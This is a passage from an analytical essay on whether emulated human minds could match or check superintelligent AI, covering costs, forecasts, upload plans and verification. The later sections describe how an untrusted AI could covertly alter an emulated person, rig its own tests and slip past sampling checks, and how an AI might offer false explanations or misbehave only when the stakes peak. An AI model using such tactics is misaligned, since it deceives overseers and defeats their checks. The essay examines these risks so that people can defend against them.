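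The memo's author guesses that distillation could capture the next few seconds of a person's responses at a reasonable cost, but is much less confident that it could capture how that person's beliefs and memories would develop over years. A distilled network might answer current questions perfectly but revise its beliefs differently than the person would after hearing a new argument. Testers would have to run the network alongside the full emulation and check whether the two diverged more than two runs of the emulation would. At a speedup of 5, a test covering ten subjective years would take two calendar years, and running the emulation alone would cost about $700 million at $40,000 per calendar hour. The emulation would also have to live through those ten years to provide the data.

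### Staying human or reaching parity

Modest changes are the easiest to defend. An emulated engineer with a built-in calculator, better concentration and a somewhat larger working memory would still be recognisably herself, and she might be able to check much more of an AI's work. But she would probably fall well short of a superintelligence. Redesigning how she learns, adding new senses and selecting over fifty generations might close the gap, but it would then be unclear whether a human had reached parity or had only been the starting point for something else.

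Competition would favour the heavier changes. *Should We Shred Whole-Brain Emulation?* predicts that employers would prefer altered emulations because they would get more done, and would ideally want workers who were not persons, because they would owe them nothing. Many uploads would also want to improve themselves. The post concludes that faithful emulations would soon give way to systems that only borrowed from the brain. This assumes that brains are easy to improve once they are software, which the difficulties above make doubtful. But if they are hard to improve, emulations could not be enhanced enough to reach parity.

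A common reply is that people already change enormously without ceasing to be themselves. A woman of eighty has little in common with the child she was at four, but few people think the child died by growing up. Bostrom uses this comparison in the title of *Why I Want to be a Posthuman When I Grow Up* (2008). He argues that becoming posthuman, which means having at least one capacity, such as intellect, far beyond the present human range, could be very good for us. He considers three reasons for doubting this, one of which is personal identity.

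The philosopher Nicholas Agar, who opposes radical enhancement, answers in *Letter from Agar to Danaher on latest IEET articles* that most children want to grow up. They love their toys but are also excited about doing what their parents do. Parents may overrule an eight-year-old who wants to join the army, because the adult she becomes will know better. But her future self has that authority only if she is going to grow up. An adult who doesn't want to become posthuman has no such future self to defer to.

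*The Personal Identity Dilemma for Transhumanism* describes a problem for people who want to upload and become posthuman. People usually argue that uploading is survivable because a person is a pattern that a machine can continue. But according to Parfit, survival is not what matters on that view, which makes it harder to explain why anyone should want to live on as a posthuman. Vinge saw a similar difficulty even in the best outcome. He thought a mind would have to keep growing to live indefinitely, and wondered what fellow-feeling it could have for the person it once was.

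Growing up is a good counterexample to the view that any large change amounts to death, but it is less reassuring about where the change will lead. Billions of people have gone through childhood, and parents who remember it can usually tell when something is going wrong. Nobody has grown into a superintelligence, so the first person to try would have no one to guide them who had already done it.

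Gradually enlarging an emulated person's mind might bring her to parity with a superintelligence. One of Deutsch's critics accepts that if engineers added hardware to his brain slowly enough for it to feel like part of his own mind, his future self could come to understand anything. But he doesn't think that future self could explain it to him as he is now, any more than he could explain the uses of advanced algebra to himself in kindergarten. People who had not enlarged their minds would have little reason to trust the emulated person, except that she had once been one of them.

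## Whether emulated humans would equal AI on the same hardware

Emulated people would gain speed, the ability to be copied and extra computing power by becoming software, but AI already has these advantages. Whether emulated people could match AI therefore depends on how much useful thinking each gets from the same hardware. At present, one emulated person would need 20,000 chips, enough to run more than a thousand copies of a leading AI model.

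### What the same chips could run

At the sceptical 2026 memo's price of $2 an hour for an H100, an hour of an emulated person's thought costs $8,000 at five times human speed and $40,000 at human speed. That is 40 to 200 times the roughly $200 an hour that a senior professional charges.

GPU rental prices have risen since their low point in late 2025. According to SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage*, the hourly price of an H100 on a one-year contract rose from $1.70 in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026. For mid-October, EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) gives a median advertised price of $3.53, compared with the transaction price of $2.74. The latest figure is $2.95 for 28 November, from EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026).

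| Price of an H100 per hour | Emulation at human speed, per hour of thought | Emulation at a speedup of 5, per hour of thought |
|---|---|---|
| $2.00 (the memo) | $40,000 | $8,000 |
| $2.35 (one-year contract, March 2026) | $47,000 | $9,400 |
| $2.74 (transactions, October 2026) | $54,800 | $10,960 |
| $2.95 (November 2026) | $59,000 | $11,800 |
| $3.53 (advertised, October 2026) | $70,600 | $14,120 |

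At the November price, an emulated professional costs 59 to 295 times as much as a biological one. Newer chips would not lower this cost. An H200 has 141 gigabytes of fast memory and rents for $6.88 an hour, and a B200 has up to 192 gigabytes and rents for $9.52. Renting enough of either to match the memory of 20,000 H100s would cost about $78,000 an hour.

None of this changes the comparison with AI very much, because AI runs on the same chips at the same prices. The memo assumes that a leading AI model occupies 8 to 16 H100s, so 20,000 H100s could run 1,250 to 2,500 copies at once. If future models need 100 chips each, the number falls to 200.

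These counts may be too favorable to emulation, since one running model usually serves many users at once. Stewart estimated that the AI chips shipped through 2027 could run 30 to 170 million agents. If those chips amount to 100 million H100-equivalents, the memo's projection for the end of 2027, the hardware for one emulated person could run 6,000 to 34,000 agents.

But a running AI model is not equivalent to a person, since it can write in a minute what takes someone an afternoon and fail at something a competent colleague would find easy. Comparing the cost of finished work is better, though still imperfect. The memo uses the example of a document of 2,000 words, or about 3,000 tokens (the words and word fragments that language models produce). At $10 to $30 per million tokens, an AI writes it for 3 to 9 cents. If an emulated person needs four subjective hours and runs at five times human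 speed, she finishes in 48 minutes. Her work costs about $47,000, roughly 500,000 to 1.6 million times as much as the AI's.

That ratio is exaggerated, because an AI may produce a lot of hidden reasoning before it starts writing, and someone may have to discard its first few attempts. If it used a hundred times as many tokens, the document would cost $3 to $9 and the ratio would fall to between 5,000 and 16,000. The emulated person might also write a better document, particularly if she has known the client for years, but it would have to be much better to justify the difference in cost.

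The comparison with a biological professional is the most direct, since the same person does the same work in both cases. It suggests that an early emulation would be worth running only when time was very short, regardless of the price of AI.

### How much computing the brain's work requires

Part of the gap arises because a detailed brain model may do far more arithmetic than thinking requires. After consulting more than 30 experts for *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes*, Carlsmith (2020) thought it more likely than not that 10^15 FLOP/s would be enough to perform any cognitive task the brain can. He put the chance that more than 10^21 FLOP/s would be necessary at under 10%. Compared with 10^15 FLOP/s, the memo's step-by-step model needs 14,000 times as much computing power, and its more efficient event-driven version needs 300 to 1,000 times as much.

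Carlsmith gave most weight to a method that counts the signals passing between neurons:

10^14 to 10^15 synapses × 0.1 to 1 spikes per second = 10^13 to 10^15 signals per second

He allowed 1 to 100 operations for each signal, which gives 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s. Modelling when 10^11 neurons fire, at 100 to a million operations per second each, gives the same range. He guessed that learning and the brain's other forms of signalling would not add much.

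Carlsmith also scaled up from the retina, the layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye. Artificial networks that predict the retina's output use perhaps 10^13 to 10^14 FLOP/s, which implies 10^16 to 10^20 FLOP/s for the whole brain. He treated this as weak evidence that his main range was too low, partly because the networks may use much more computation than necessary.

His estimate is of how much computing power would be enough for human-level thought, not the minimum needed. He compares it to counting the bricks in an old bridge, which shows how many are enough to build one but not whether a better design would use fewer. The estimate also doesn't apply to emulations, because the program he has in mind need not resemble any particular person. He adds that the right software "may be very hard to create". If someone did create it, 20,000 H100s, each with a peak of about 10^15 FLOP/s,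 might do the work of 20,000 people.

He also counted only arithmetic, whereas an emulation is limited mainly by memory. If the simplest common neuron model turned out to be good enough, an event-driven emulation would need only about 2 × 10^16 FLOP/s, most of it for synapses. But storing the synapses would still take nearly as many chips as before. The emulated person might think faster on those chips if they could move the data quickly enough.

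### Why a copied brain may stay less efficient

The human brain had to fit in a skull, run on little energy, grow from a limited genome and work with slow, unreliable parts. It also evolved through changes to earlier brains, without the option of starting the design again. Carlsmith considers these constraints, along with noise and redundancy among neurons, as reasons to suspect that far less computation might do the same work. An AI designer can ignore most of these constraints, but a faithful emulation reproduces their effects on the brain.

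An emulation would also spend computation on functions that have little to do with abstract thought, such as controlling a body and seeing. Carlsmith calculates that a small artificial network could sort ten images a second into 1,000 categories, with roughly human accuracy, using about 10^10 FLOP/s. He puts the visual cortex at 1–10% of the brain's neurons. On the memo's figures, just updating those neurons would take 300,000 to 3 million times as much arithmetic. This comparison is also inexact, because the visual cortex does much more than sort pictures and artificial networks make mistakes that people don't, but someone who only wanted pictures sorted would have no reason to emulate a visual cortex.

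The same problem affects every attempt to reduce the computing power an emulation needs. AI engineers can change a system completely as long as its answers remain as good, but any change to an emulation must leave the emulated human the same person.

The gap could still narrow. A chip with more memory and fewer matrix circuits than the H100 would suit a brain model better, but someone would have to pay to develop it. Compressing the emulation could help more. At one bit per synapse, it would fit on about 270 H100s. That is 17 to 34 times as many chips as one leading AI model needs today, but less than three times as many as a future model that needed 100. It is unknown whether anything recognisable as the original person would survive such compression.

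The memo predicts that purpose-built AI will stay ahead even of compressed emulations, and that people could train an AI to do almost any cognitive task better and more cheaply than any human. It is hard to be sure the claim holds so broadly, but AI developers can look for improvements without having to preserve a particular person, and that advantage seems likely to last.

### What AI could already do in late 2026

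On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's AI model, Claude. The hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, had been open since 1859. The proof is 17 million lines long and written in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every logical step. In *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, Williams (2026) writes that this is probably more than all the Lean code humans have ever written.

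*A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) collects reporting on how the work was done. Alpöge guided Claude for months. The number theorist Filippo Nuccio said the argument draws on most of the number theory of the last fifty years. In October, OpenAI had released 377 mathematical results, most of which its AI had produced from a single prompt.

An unmodified human would find this difficult to match just by running faster. Suppose a brilliant number theorist could have found the proof after thirty years of study. At a speedup of 5, she would take six calendar years. To finish in six months, she would need a speedup of 60, well beyond what the memo's machine could provide.

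In *An Atlas of the Riemann Proof*, Zador compares Claude's approach to that of Deep Blue, the computer that beat Garry Kasparov at chess in 1997 by searching through far more moves than he could. Zador is not a mathematician, and his comparison leaves out Alpöge's guidance. But if he is broadly right, the proof came from a very large number of thinking steps that each took fairly little compute, and an emulated person who occupies 20,000 chips is at the greatest disadvantage in that kind of work.

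He also recalls that in October the mathematician Terence Tao said on a podcast that the problem was still beyond AI, and suggested that humans and AI together might make further progress around 2050. The proof came five weeks later. Schons's optimistic date for a human emulation is the late 2040s, and nobody can confidently predict what AI capabilities the emulated person would have to match by then.

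### When emulated people could still match AI

Governments might halt AI development while emulation continues. Emulated people could then spend decades speeding up, copying and enlarging themselves until they matched AI that was no longer improving. The online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It* treats human enhancement as no substitute for such a halt, which fits the evidence on relative efficiency. But a halt to research would not remove existing models. If it had begun in December 2026, emulated people would still have had to match an AI that had helped prove the Riemann hypothesis. A halt would also deprive emulation researchers of better AI, so it would have to last longer, and it might end too soon.

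A second possibility is a common limit on what AI and emulated people may do. The limit would have to apply to abilities or actions rather than chips, because two rivals with 20,000 chips each could have one emulated person on one side and more than a thousand AI models on the other. For example, a law might forbid an AI from carrying out any major plan until emulated reviewers had checked it. The AI could still think faster than the reviewers, but it would have to act at their pace. The drawback is that such a law would delay useful plans along with dangerous ones.

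The third possibility is to give emulated people most of the hardware. If an emulation needs h chips and an AI needs a, equal numbers of each require emulated people to have a share of

h / (h + a)

If an emulation needs 20,000 chips and an AI needs 16, giving each emulated person one AI counterpart would put 99.92% of the hardware into emulations. If an AI needs 100 chips, the share is 99.5%. Dividing all the AI hardware of July 2026 this way would support about 2,200 emulated people and 2,200 AIs, and the AIs might still be better at mathematics. If compression reduced an emulation to 270 chips and an AI needed 100, the emulations' share would fall to 73%. A political settlement on those terms is at least imaginable, though the chips' owners would give up a great deal of cheap labour.

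In some work, emulated humans and AI would be closer to equal even without any agreement. An AI has to wait for cells to grow just as an emulated biologist does, though the AI could run many more experiments in that time or choose better ones.

### Following and checking an AI's work

Checking is the most modest goal, and some results can be checked without emulation. According to the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), volunteers confirmed Alpöge's proof within about a day without having to understand the argument. Dozens of people compiled the code, two separate tools compared the theorem it proved with the standard statement of the hypothesis, which experts had already vetted, and several independent programs checked the logic.

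Mathematicians do not yet understand the AI proof of the Riemann Hypothesis. *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026) quotes the mathematician Kevin Buzzard: "At the minute, we don’t even know why the theorem is true". A written version of the proof would fill about 60,000 pages, according to *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026). At 20 pages a working day, a mathematician would need about twelve years to read it, and an emulated mathematician running five times faster would need about two and a half.

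Mathematicians are unlikely to read it that way, because they can look for a shorter argument. Twelve days after the release, *The Riemann Hypothesis for humans* (Holtz, 2026) gave a short derivation that built on a simplification and an exposition by two other people. The derivation leaves one necessary bound unproved, so it doesn't replace the original, but it shows biological humans beginning to follow a result they did not find. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson expects it to take years to distil the ideas. An emulated mathematician running five times faster than a biological one could do five years of that work in one.

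Emulated people could therefore realistically hope to follow a single argument if its ideas are within human reach, but they are less likely to keep up with everything an AI produces. If each of OpenAI's 377 results took one mathematician a month to digest, then at a speedup of 5, the 22 emulations that fit on 1% of the world's AI hardware could finish in about 23 days, for roughly $700 million. Hiring 377 biological mathematicians for a month at $200 an hour would cost $12 million. Emulation makes sense here only if the work can't be divided or the deadline is too close for ordinary people to meet.

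Emulated reviewers would also compete with AI. Torres describes a 940-page proof of the generalised Riemann hypothesis, written without AI, that appeared on the same day as Alpöge's. One expert had been reading it for months. Within about eight hours of its release, several people had reported problems they had found with the help of AI models. A biological reviewer with a good AI assistant might be a better checker than an emulated person without one, if the assistant was trustworthy.

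Following an AI's explanation also depends on whether the explanation is honest. Shulman points out that an AGI trying to help would understand very well what a person wanted to communicate, and presumably it could explain itself well too. An AI with other aims could offer a plausible account of reasoning it had never used. An explanation can also fail to match the underlying reasoning without deceit. Torres cites a paper by Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, who found that the Lean proof accompanying OpenAI's result on the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow did not correspond to the written proof. Someone who studied the written proof, however quickly, would have followed a different argument from the one the computer had checked.

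Most important decisions can't be checked by a program the way Lean checks mathematical proofs. When an AI proposes a treaty or a new power grid, reviewers have to judge whether its assumptions are true and whether the goal is a good one. If there were too many decisions to review, they could check a random sample. If they found no faults in 300, they could be about 95% confident that fewer than 1% of the decisions were faulty. This would work well for honest mistakes, but it would probably miss an AI that behaved badly only once, when the stakes were highest.

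An emulated person could more easily meet the goal of deciding what she wants. Her speed would give her more time before a deadline to question an AI's plan, look for alternatives and change her mind. She would not need to be as clever as the AI to do this, and a cheaper AI could not replace her, because the decision is supposed to be hers. She would still have to rely on someone to tell her accurately what the plan would do.

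## Who would make the first emulations, and who could check them

An emulated reviewer can keep an AI honest only if that AI has not altered her, which depends on who makes the emulation. It could be made by people before superintelligence exists, by a superintelligence they trust, or by one they don't. On current forecasts, people will probably not make one before superintelligence exists unless AI development stops.

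### Davidad's plan to upload researchers

The best-known plan for making the first emulations comes from David Dalrymple, an AI safety researcher known as davidad. He called it the first concrete plan he had seen that might produce human uploads before 2040, given unlimited funding. The appeal was that uploaded AI safety researchers could do more work by running faster. He discussed the plan with Lisa Thiergart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and Anders Sandberg in the 2023 dialogue *Does davidad's uploading moonshot work?*

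The usual argument for scanning only the brain's cell membranes and synapses starts from how quickly people react. Chemicals in the brain don't have time to travel farther than the tiny gap at a synapse, so the rest of the processing must be electrical. Voltages exist only across cell membranes, so a scan could ignore most of a cell's contents.

Davidad accepted this but thought their shapes would not be enough. Proteins in the membrane determine how a neuron responds to signals, and he expected dozens of kinds to matter. He gave about a 70% chance that measuring these proteins would be a serious obstacle, and about 30% for glia, the brain's other main type of cell.

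He also estimated the cost of the microscopes. Expanding the tissue 11-fold in each direction would turn 1,400 cubic centimetres into about 1.9 cubic metres, and one microscope can image 10^−14 cubic metres a second. Ten years is about 3 × 10^8 seconds, so the scan would need

1.9 / (10^−14 × 3 × 10^8) ≈ 600,000 microscopes

At $200,000 each, they would cost about $120 billion. X-rays from particle accelerators might do the job for $3 billion, but only if a synapse's shape reveals which proteins it contains. Researchers would have to measure the proteins in many samples to find out.

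Sandberg worried more about what would happen when a simulation didn't match living tissue. The cause might be an error in the program, the scan or the experiment, or something nobody had thought to measure. Davidad suggested practising on organoids, which are small clumps of human neurons grown in a laboratory. Researchers can record their activity while they are alive and then scan them. This would test many parts of the process, but an organoid has no behaviour or memories for an emulation to reproduce.

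The plan's biggest weakness came up in the comments, where Davidad said that uploads made by any process he knew of would probably be unable to learn or form memories. One commenter guessed that a mathematics olympiad gold medallist uploaded on her way into the exam would still do well. Another replied that she had done most of the difficult thinking during months of study, and that an upload who could never do that again would be of little use. Davidad thought such uploads might be enough if people can break hard problems into many short, separate tasks, but he was unsure whether they can. He also thought that even uploads who could learn would not save the world, which was partly why he was no longer pursuing the idea.

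It is also unclear who would volunteer. Since the scan kills the person, one commenter expected volunteers to be unusual and possibly fanatical. Others pointed out that mountaineers and early pilots accepted a high risk of death, and that someone with a few weeks to live has little to lose. Risk-takers and the dying probably include suitable people, but they may not be the people everyone else would choose as representatives.

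### Emulation and AI forecasts compared

*Futures with Digital Minds* (Caviola and Saad, 2025) reports a survey of 67 experts about when computers might have subjective experiences. The experts thought brain simulations more likely than machine learning systems to be capable of experience in principle, but their median probability that the first computer to have experiences would be a brain simulation was 15%, compared with 50% for a machine learning system. Most of the experts (89%) thought conscious computers of any kind were unlikely to arrive before AGI. Some wrote that emulations, if anyone ever made them, would probably come in the distant future, after AGI, or both.

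These figures are only indirect evidence about whether emulation or AGI will come first. An AGI might not be conscious, so an emulation could be the first conscious computer and still arrive after AGI. Caviola and Saad also warn that their sample probably included too many people who take digital minds seriously. One might expect such people to be unusually hopeful about brain simulations, which makes the low figure for simulations more striking.

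AI timelines have since become much shorter. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, predict that a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. By this they mean roughly that a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Their main evidence is an estimate by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI, from which they calculate that AI has already sped up progress at one company to 1.7 times its earlier rate. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive forecast had given such a speedup less than a 4% chance by November 2026.

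Other forecasts are slower. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), written for the research organisation RAND, reviews several methods. The table compares some of its figures with the forecasts for human emulation given earlier.

| Event | Source | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Superhuman AI researcher | Lifland and colleagues | probably 2027 |
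| AGI | prediction markets and computing trends, in Sarma and colleagues | 2030s |
| Machines better than humans at every task | 2023 survey of AI researchers, in Sarma and colleagues | 2047 |
| Human emulation, optimistic estimate | Schons | late 2040s |
| Human emulation | survey of neuroscientists | around 2125 |

Emulation has a realistic chance of coming first only under the slowest AI forecast and Schons's optimistic estimate, which is for a generic brain and not a particular person. The slowest forecast also looks the least reliable. *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compared 18 months of AI forecasts with what happened and found that almost everyone except the leaders of AI companies had expected slower progress.

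The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026) describes a project to train a model of the human brain on data that scientists plan to collect over five years. Even if they start immediately, they won't finish collecting the data until about 2031, and the resulting model may not be an emulation of anyone.

### Whether emulation research would speed up AI

Opponents of emulation research fear that it would speed up AI development. Some components of the brain are much easier to copy than others, so researchers would have useful pieces of a mind years before they could emulate a whole person. Shulman gives the example of the algorithms of cortical columns, small repeated circuits in the brain's outer layer. The work would be hard to keep secret in a project that needed thousands of people. Researchers could avoid the most dangerous discoveries by not studying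 how neurons learn, but then the emulated person could not learn.

The sceptical 2026 memo on emulation estimates this effect at less than a day. It assumes that neuroscience contributes about 3% of AI progress, and that investing $100 million in emulation would equal about 7% of a year's spending on the relevant kinds of neuroscience. Multiplying these gives about 0.2% of a year, or 0.8 days. With more generous assumptions, the figure rises to four days. The 3% is a judgement based on the history of deep learning, in which few of the main advances since the 1990s came from studying the brain.

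Opponents can accept that history but argue that AI developers have taken little from neuroscience because neuroscientists have had little to offer, and that this would change if a project came close to emulating a person. The effect of an average $100 million of research is a poor guide to that case. The memo does allow for a breakthrough. A 20% chance per decade of one that saves AI developers five years would amount to an average speedup of 10%, about three times the memo's main assumption.

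The danger therefore seems small for early research and harder to dismiss for a nearly finished project. It also matters less the sooner AI is expected to arrive. If Lifland and colleagues are right about 2027, a discovery about the brain would have to come within months to make much difference to when AI arrives.

### What a trusted AI would still have to wait for

If AI comes first, it could do most of the remaining research. Davidad listed the tasks in the order he expected AI to speed them up. He put neuron-tracing software first, because AI had been improving it since 2017, followed by models of how the brain's activity changes. He put running a huge fleet of microscopes last, including repairs and spare parts. Sandberg thought AI assistants could quickly check a simulation for mistakes, but that it would still be difficult to work out what a model had left out.

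The memo estimates that even a superintelligence would need at least six months to emulate a person, and more realistically over a year. It could design experiments and trace neurons almost instantly, but it would still have to wait for chemical and biological processes to run.

The AI would begin by finding out how neurons change with experience. Laboratories would grow neurons, which take one to three months to mature, then stimulate them and destroy them to measure the result. Nobody knows how many measurements the AI would need. A million would cost about $100 million, and a hundred million would cost $5–10 billion. The AI might simulate the molecules instead. Simulation currently costs $20,000 to $2 million per measurement, compared with $30 to $100 in a laboratory, but better algorithms could greatly reduce the cost.

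Tests on mice would come next. Scanning would destroy the brain, so a team that scanned a human brain and then found it had missed an important molecule could not scan it again. The memo allows about two months for each attempt to build, test and correct the process, and several may be necessary. A cautious team might also want to emulate a monkey.

Scanning a person would make sense only after that. The brain would have to be divided into about 1.2 million blocks of one cubic millimetre, each taking four or five days to process. Even with many machines working in parallel, the chemical preparation would take several weeks. Finishing the scan in a year would require about 16,000 fast microscopes, and finishing in three months would require about 64,000. The six-month estimate assumes roughly $10 billion of equipment and no serious mistakes.

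A superintelligence might find a shortcut. The memo considers this unlikely because any method would have to extract petabytes of information from deep inside the brain, but it acknowledges only a limited search for alternatives. A year is therefore a reasonable planning estimate, but not a firm lower limit.

If people can trust the AI, waiting a year is not a serious problem. But they would have to establish that trust before the first emulation existed, so emulated people could not help them do it. Emulation would then not have solved the original problem of living safely alongside a superintelligence, though it could still be worth having as insurance against the AI changing later, or because people wanted to be its peers.

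### Finishing before a halt collapses

In the memo's most favourable scenario for emulation, a worldwide halt stops AI development when AI is good enough to help with the research but not yet superintelligent. The halt could collapse before anyone finishes an emulation. Earlier investment could reduce this risk by helping researchers finish sooner.

Suppose the halt has a constant risk h of collapsing each month, and emulation takes T months. The chance that the halt lasts long enough is e^(−hT). Finishing Δ months sooner helps only if the halt would have collapsed during those last Δ months. For a small Δ, the chance of that is about

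h × Δ × e^(−hT)

A very stable halt would probably have lasted anyway, and a very fragile one would have collapsed long before. The gain is greatest when h = 1/T, so that the halt lasts T months on average, which gives

maximum gain = Δ / (eT)

The memo sets T at 12 months. It estimates that $100 million spent before AGI would save only about 0.3 months, because an advanced AI could quickly redo most of the earlier work. The maximum gain is then 0.3 / (2.718 × 12), or about 0.9%. The gain would be about 0.3% if the monthly risk of collapse were 1%, and less than 0.04% if it were 50%.

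The result depends heavily on the 0.3-month figure, which is a guess. If early research halved the time from twelve months to six, the greatest possible gain would be 25%. Halving it would require people to do much of the slow laboratory work in advance, but the memo expects the hardest part, learning how neurons change, to need near-AGI abilities.

Making the halt more durable would help far more than saving a few days. With a monthly risk of 1/12, a halt has a 37% chance of lasting a year. Halving the risk raises this to 61%, a gain about 26 times the most that saving 0.3 months could provide. Governments that wanted emulated people to catch up would therefore do better to focus on enforcing the halt than on speeding up the scan.

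### How an untrusted AI could alter someone

In the worst case, people ask an untrusted superintelligence to emulate them. Shulman's warning about brain implants applies even more strongly here, because the AI would read every connection in a person's brain and write every connection in the copy.

The alteration could be small, and even accidental. In *Faithful simulation*, Yudkowsky gives the example of an AI that is told to upload someone and turns them into a psychopath through a tiny, systematic error in its model of serotonin. Since no copy can be exact, the AI would have to decide which differences were acceptable. Anyone who wanted to change the person could hide the change among those differences.

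Testing whether the emulation's errors are smaller than the brain's natural noise would not prevent this. Noise pushes a person's decisions in different directions on different days, while a deliberate change could push them slightly in the same direction every time. Suppose a woman would approve half of the AI's borderline requests, and a small change in her emulation raises that share to 55%. At the usual standard of evidence, testers would need nearly 800 borderline cases to have an 80% chance of noticing, even if they knew exactly how often she approved such requests before the change.

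The AI would also have many chances to make the change. It could design a scanner that missed certain receptors, choose a convenient value where the data were incomplete, or adjust how the model learned so that the person changed gradually over several years. If it also wrote the tests, it could make sure they measured something other than what it had changed. Human engineers who found one of these faults might reasonably take it for an honest mistake.

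The emulated woman might not notice either. She would remember her childhood and recognise her husband, and she might sincerely say that she felt like herself. If the change had made her slightly more trusting, she would probably have plausible reasons for trusting the AI and no memory of having been more suspicious.

### Independent teams

The most promising check is to divide the work. One team could build the scanner and another the neuron models, while a third ran tests that it kept secret from both. Two teams could also trace the same images with different software and compare the results, but they would have to keep the original images. Storing even 10 exabytes of compressed images would cost $2.4 billion a year at ordinary cloud prices of $20 per terabyte per month.

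Checking a random sample would take less work, but it would be unlikely to catch a targeted change. Suppose an AI altered 100 of the 1.2 million blocks, perhaps in the small region of the brainstem that contains most of the brain's serotonin neurons. Inspectors who re-examined 300 blocks at random would have only about a 2.5% chance of including any of the altered blocks. Checking every block in the regions that affect mood, motivation and trust would work better, but the inspectors would need to know which regions those were.

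The teams could also test the process on cases with known answers. Sandberg's version, mentioned in the dialogue, starts with an artificial neural network that performs a known calculation. Programmers disguise it as biological tissue, produce fake scans of it, and see whether the emulation software recovers the original calculation. This is a good way to find unintentional errors, but an AI that could tell fake scans from real ones could pass every test and still alter the first human emulated.

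Separate teams are only as independent as the AI they use. If they all relied on copies of the same superintelligence, their results might agree because it had made the same change to each emulation. If they used weaker AI that people already understood, the work would take longer, and a superintelligence might hide a change that the teams couldn't find.

### Comparing the emulation with the original

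Because the scan destroys the original, the ideal test of an emulation is impossible. That test would give the emulation and the living original the same problems for several years. If their answers differed more than the original's own answers differed from one week to the next, something would be wrong.

The person could instead answer thousands of questions before the scan. She should answer some of them twice, so that testers would know how consistent she was. The answers should be kept somewhere the AI could not read them. Comparing the emulation's answers with hers might catch a large change in her opinions. It would be worse at catching a change in how she learned, because nobody could know what she would have thought five years later.

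An AI with a complete scan of her brain might also predict the sealed answers. It could then build an emulation that answered familiar questions as she would but chose differently when a new and important decision came up. Sandberg expected that researchers could tell a real emulation from a merely "humanish" system by examining whether it gave its answers for normal human reasons. He quoted the philosopher Daniel Dennett's principle that the simplest way to fake many things is to be them. This is reassuring about accidental errors, but an AI that had copied nearly all of a person would only have to fake the small part it had changed.

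### Questions for friends

Friends could ask an emulated woman about a private joke, a quarrel that only she and the friend knew about, or how she would comfort a particular relative. They would quickly notice if she had become cruel or lost ten years of memories. They could also ask about things nobody had thought to write down beforehand, which a laboratory test could not cover.

Private memories are a weak test of values, however, because an AI that wanted to influence her would have good reason to leave her memories intact. Her friends would also expect her to seem different after dying and waking up in a computer, so they might excuse changes that should worry them. Some would want her back so badly that they would judge poorly.

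Together, these checks could catch many honest mistakes and make a crude alteration risky to attempt. None of them would reliably detect a small change by an AI that understood the brain much better than the people checking its work. A computer could verify a proof that the emulation program followed its written specification, but no proof could show that the specification described the woman who had been scanned.

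## What the owner of the hardware can do to an emulated person

Even if the scan goes well, nobody tampers with the result, and an emulated woman is exactly who she was before, she still needs a computer to run on. Whoever controls that computer controls the program that produces her thoughts. Premise 4 of the case for emulation holds that matching AI in capability ends human dependence on it, but this is doubtful if the AI controls the computer she runs on.

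### The host's powers

*Sims and Vulnerability* (Chomanski 2022) builds on a warning in *Ethics of brain emulations* (Sandberg 2014) that anyone with access to the system could erase or change an emulated person, or copy her without her noticing. The table adds four more powers.

| Power | What the host does | Nearest counterpart for someone with a body |
|---|---|---|
| Pause | Stops computing her next state | General anaesthetic |
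| Slow | Computes fewer of her states each second | None (sedation dulls thought but does not slow it evenly) |
| Copy | Saves her state and starts it on other machines | None |
| Read | Records the activity of her neurons | Interrogation, surveillance, coarse brain scans |
| Edit | Changes her synapses or the rules by which they learn | Drugs, brain surgery, indoctrination |
| Feed false experience | Replaces the signals from her senses | Forgery, propaganda, an elaborate hoax |
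| Delete | Erases her state and any backups | Killing |

An emulated person would not feel a pause. The host could stop her in the middle of a sentence and restart her a month later, and she would finish the sentence. If the host also controlled her clock and her news, she might never find out. Slowing her down would be equally hard to detect and could decide a negotiation. If she had a week to study a treaty, running her at half human speed would leave her only three and a half days of thinking time. According to Gizmodo, Sandberg has asked whether emulated people should have a right to run in real time so that they can deal with everyone else.

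Chomanski imagines a device hidden in someone's body that lets another person change her mood, intelligence and personality, or kill her, by remote control. This is similar to the power a hardware owner would have to edit or delete an emulated person. But the hardware owner could also copy the emulated person and control whether she sees the real world.

Copying also makes the other powers more useful. A host who could not interpret an emulated person's neural activity could start a copy, question her and delete her. A host who was unsure what an edit would do could try it on a copy first. The philosophers Eric Schwitzgebel and Mara Garza, whom Chomanski quotes, compare such a host to a god, who can work miracles, resurrect the dead and change the past by returning to a saved state. They conclude that the host would also have a god's obligations, which may be true, but an emulated person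 could not enforce them.

False experience is the most serious threat to an emulated person who hopes to check an AI's work. She would read the AI's plan on a virtual screen, look up its claims in a virtual library and discuss them with colleagues over a virtual phone, and the host could alter all three. Even if she ran a proof through a program she trusted, the host would deliver the result and could falsify it. If she noticed an inconsistency, the host could correct it and restore her to a state saved before she noticed.

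An emulated person could be safer than someone with a body in one respect. If five hosts on different continents each kept a backup, all five would have to erase their copies to kill her. But any of the five could also secretly run its copy. Storing a 1.6-petabyte emulation would cost about $32,000 a month at ordinary cloud prices, less than running it for an hour.

### Thieves and hosts

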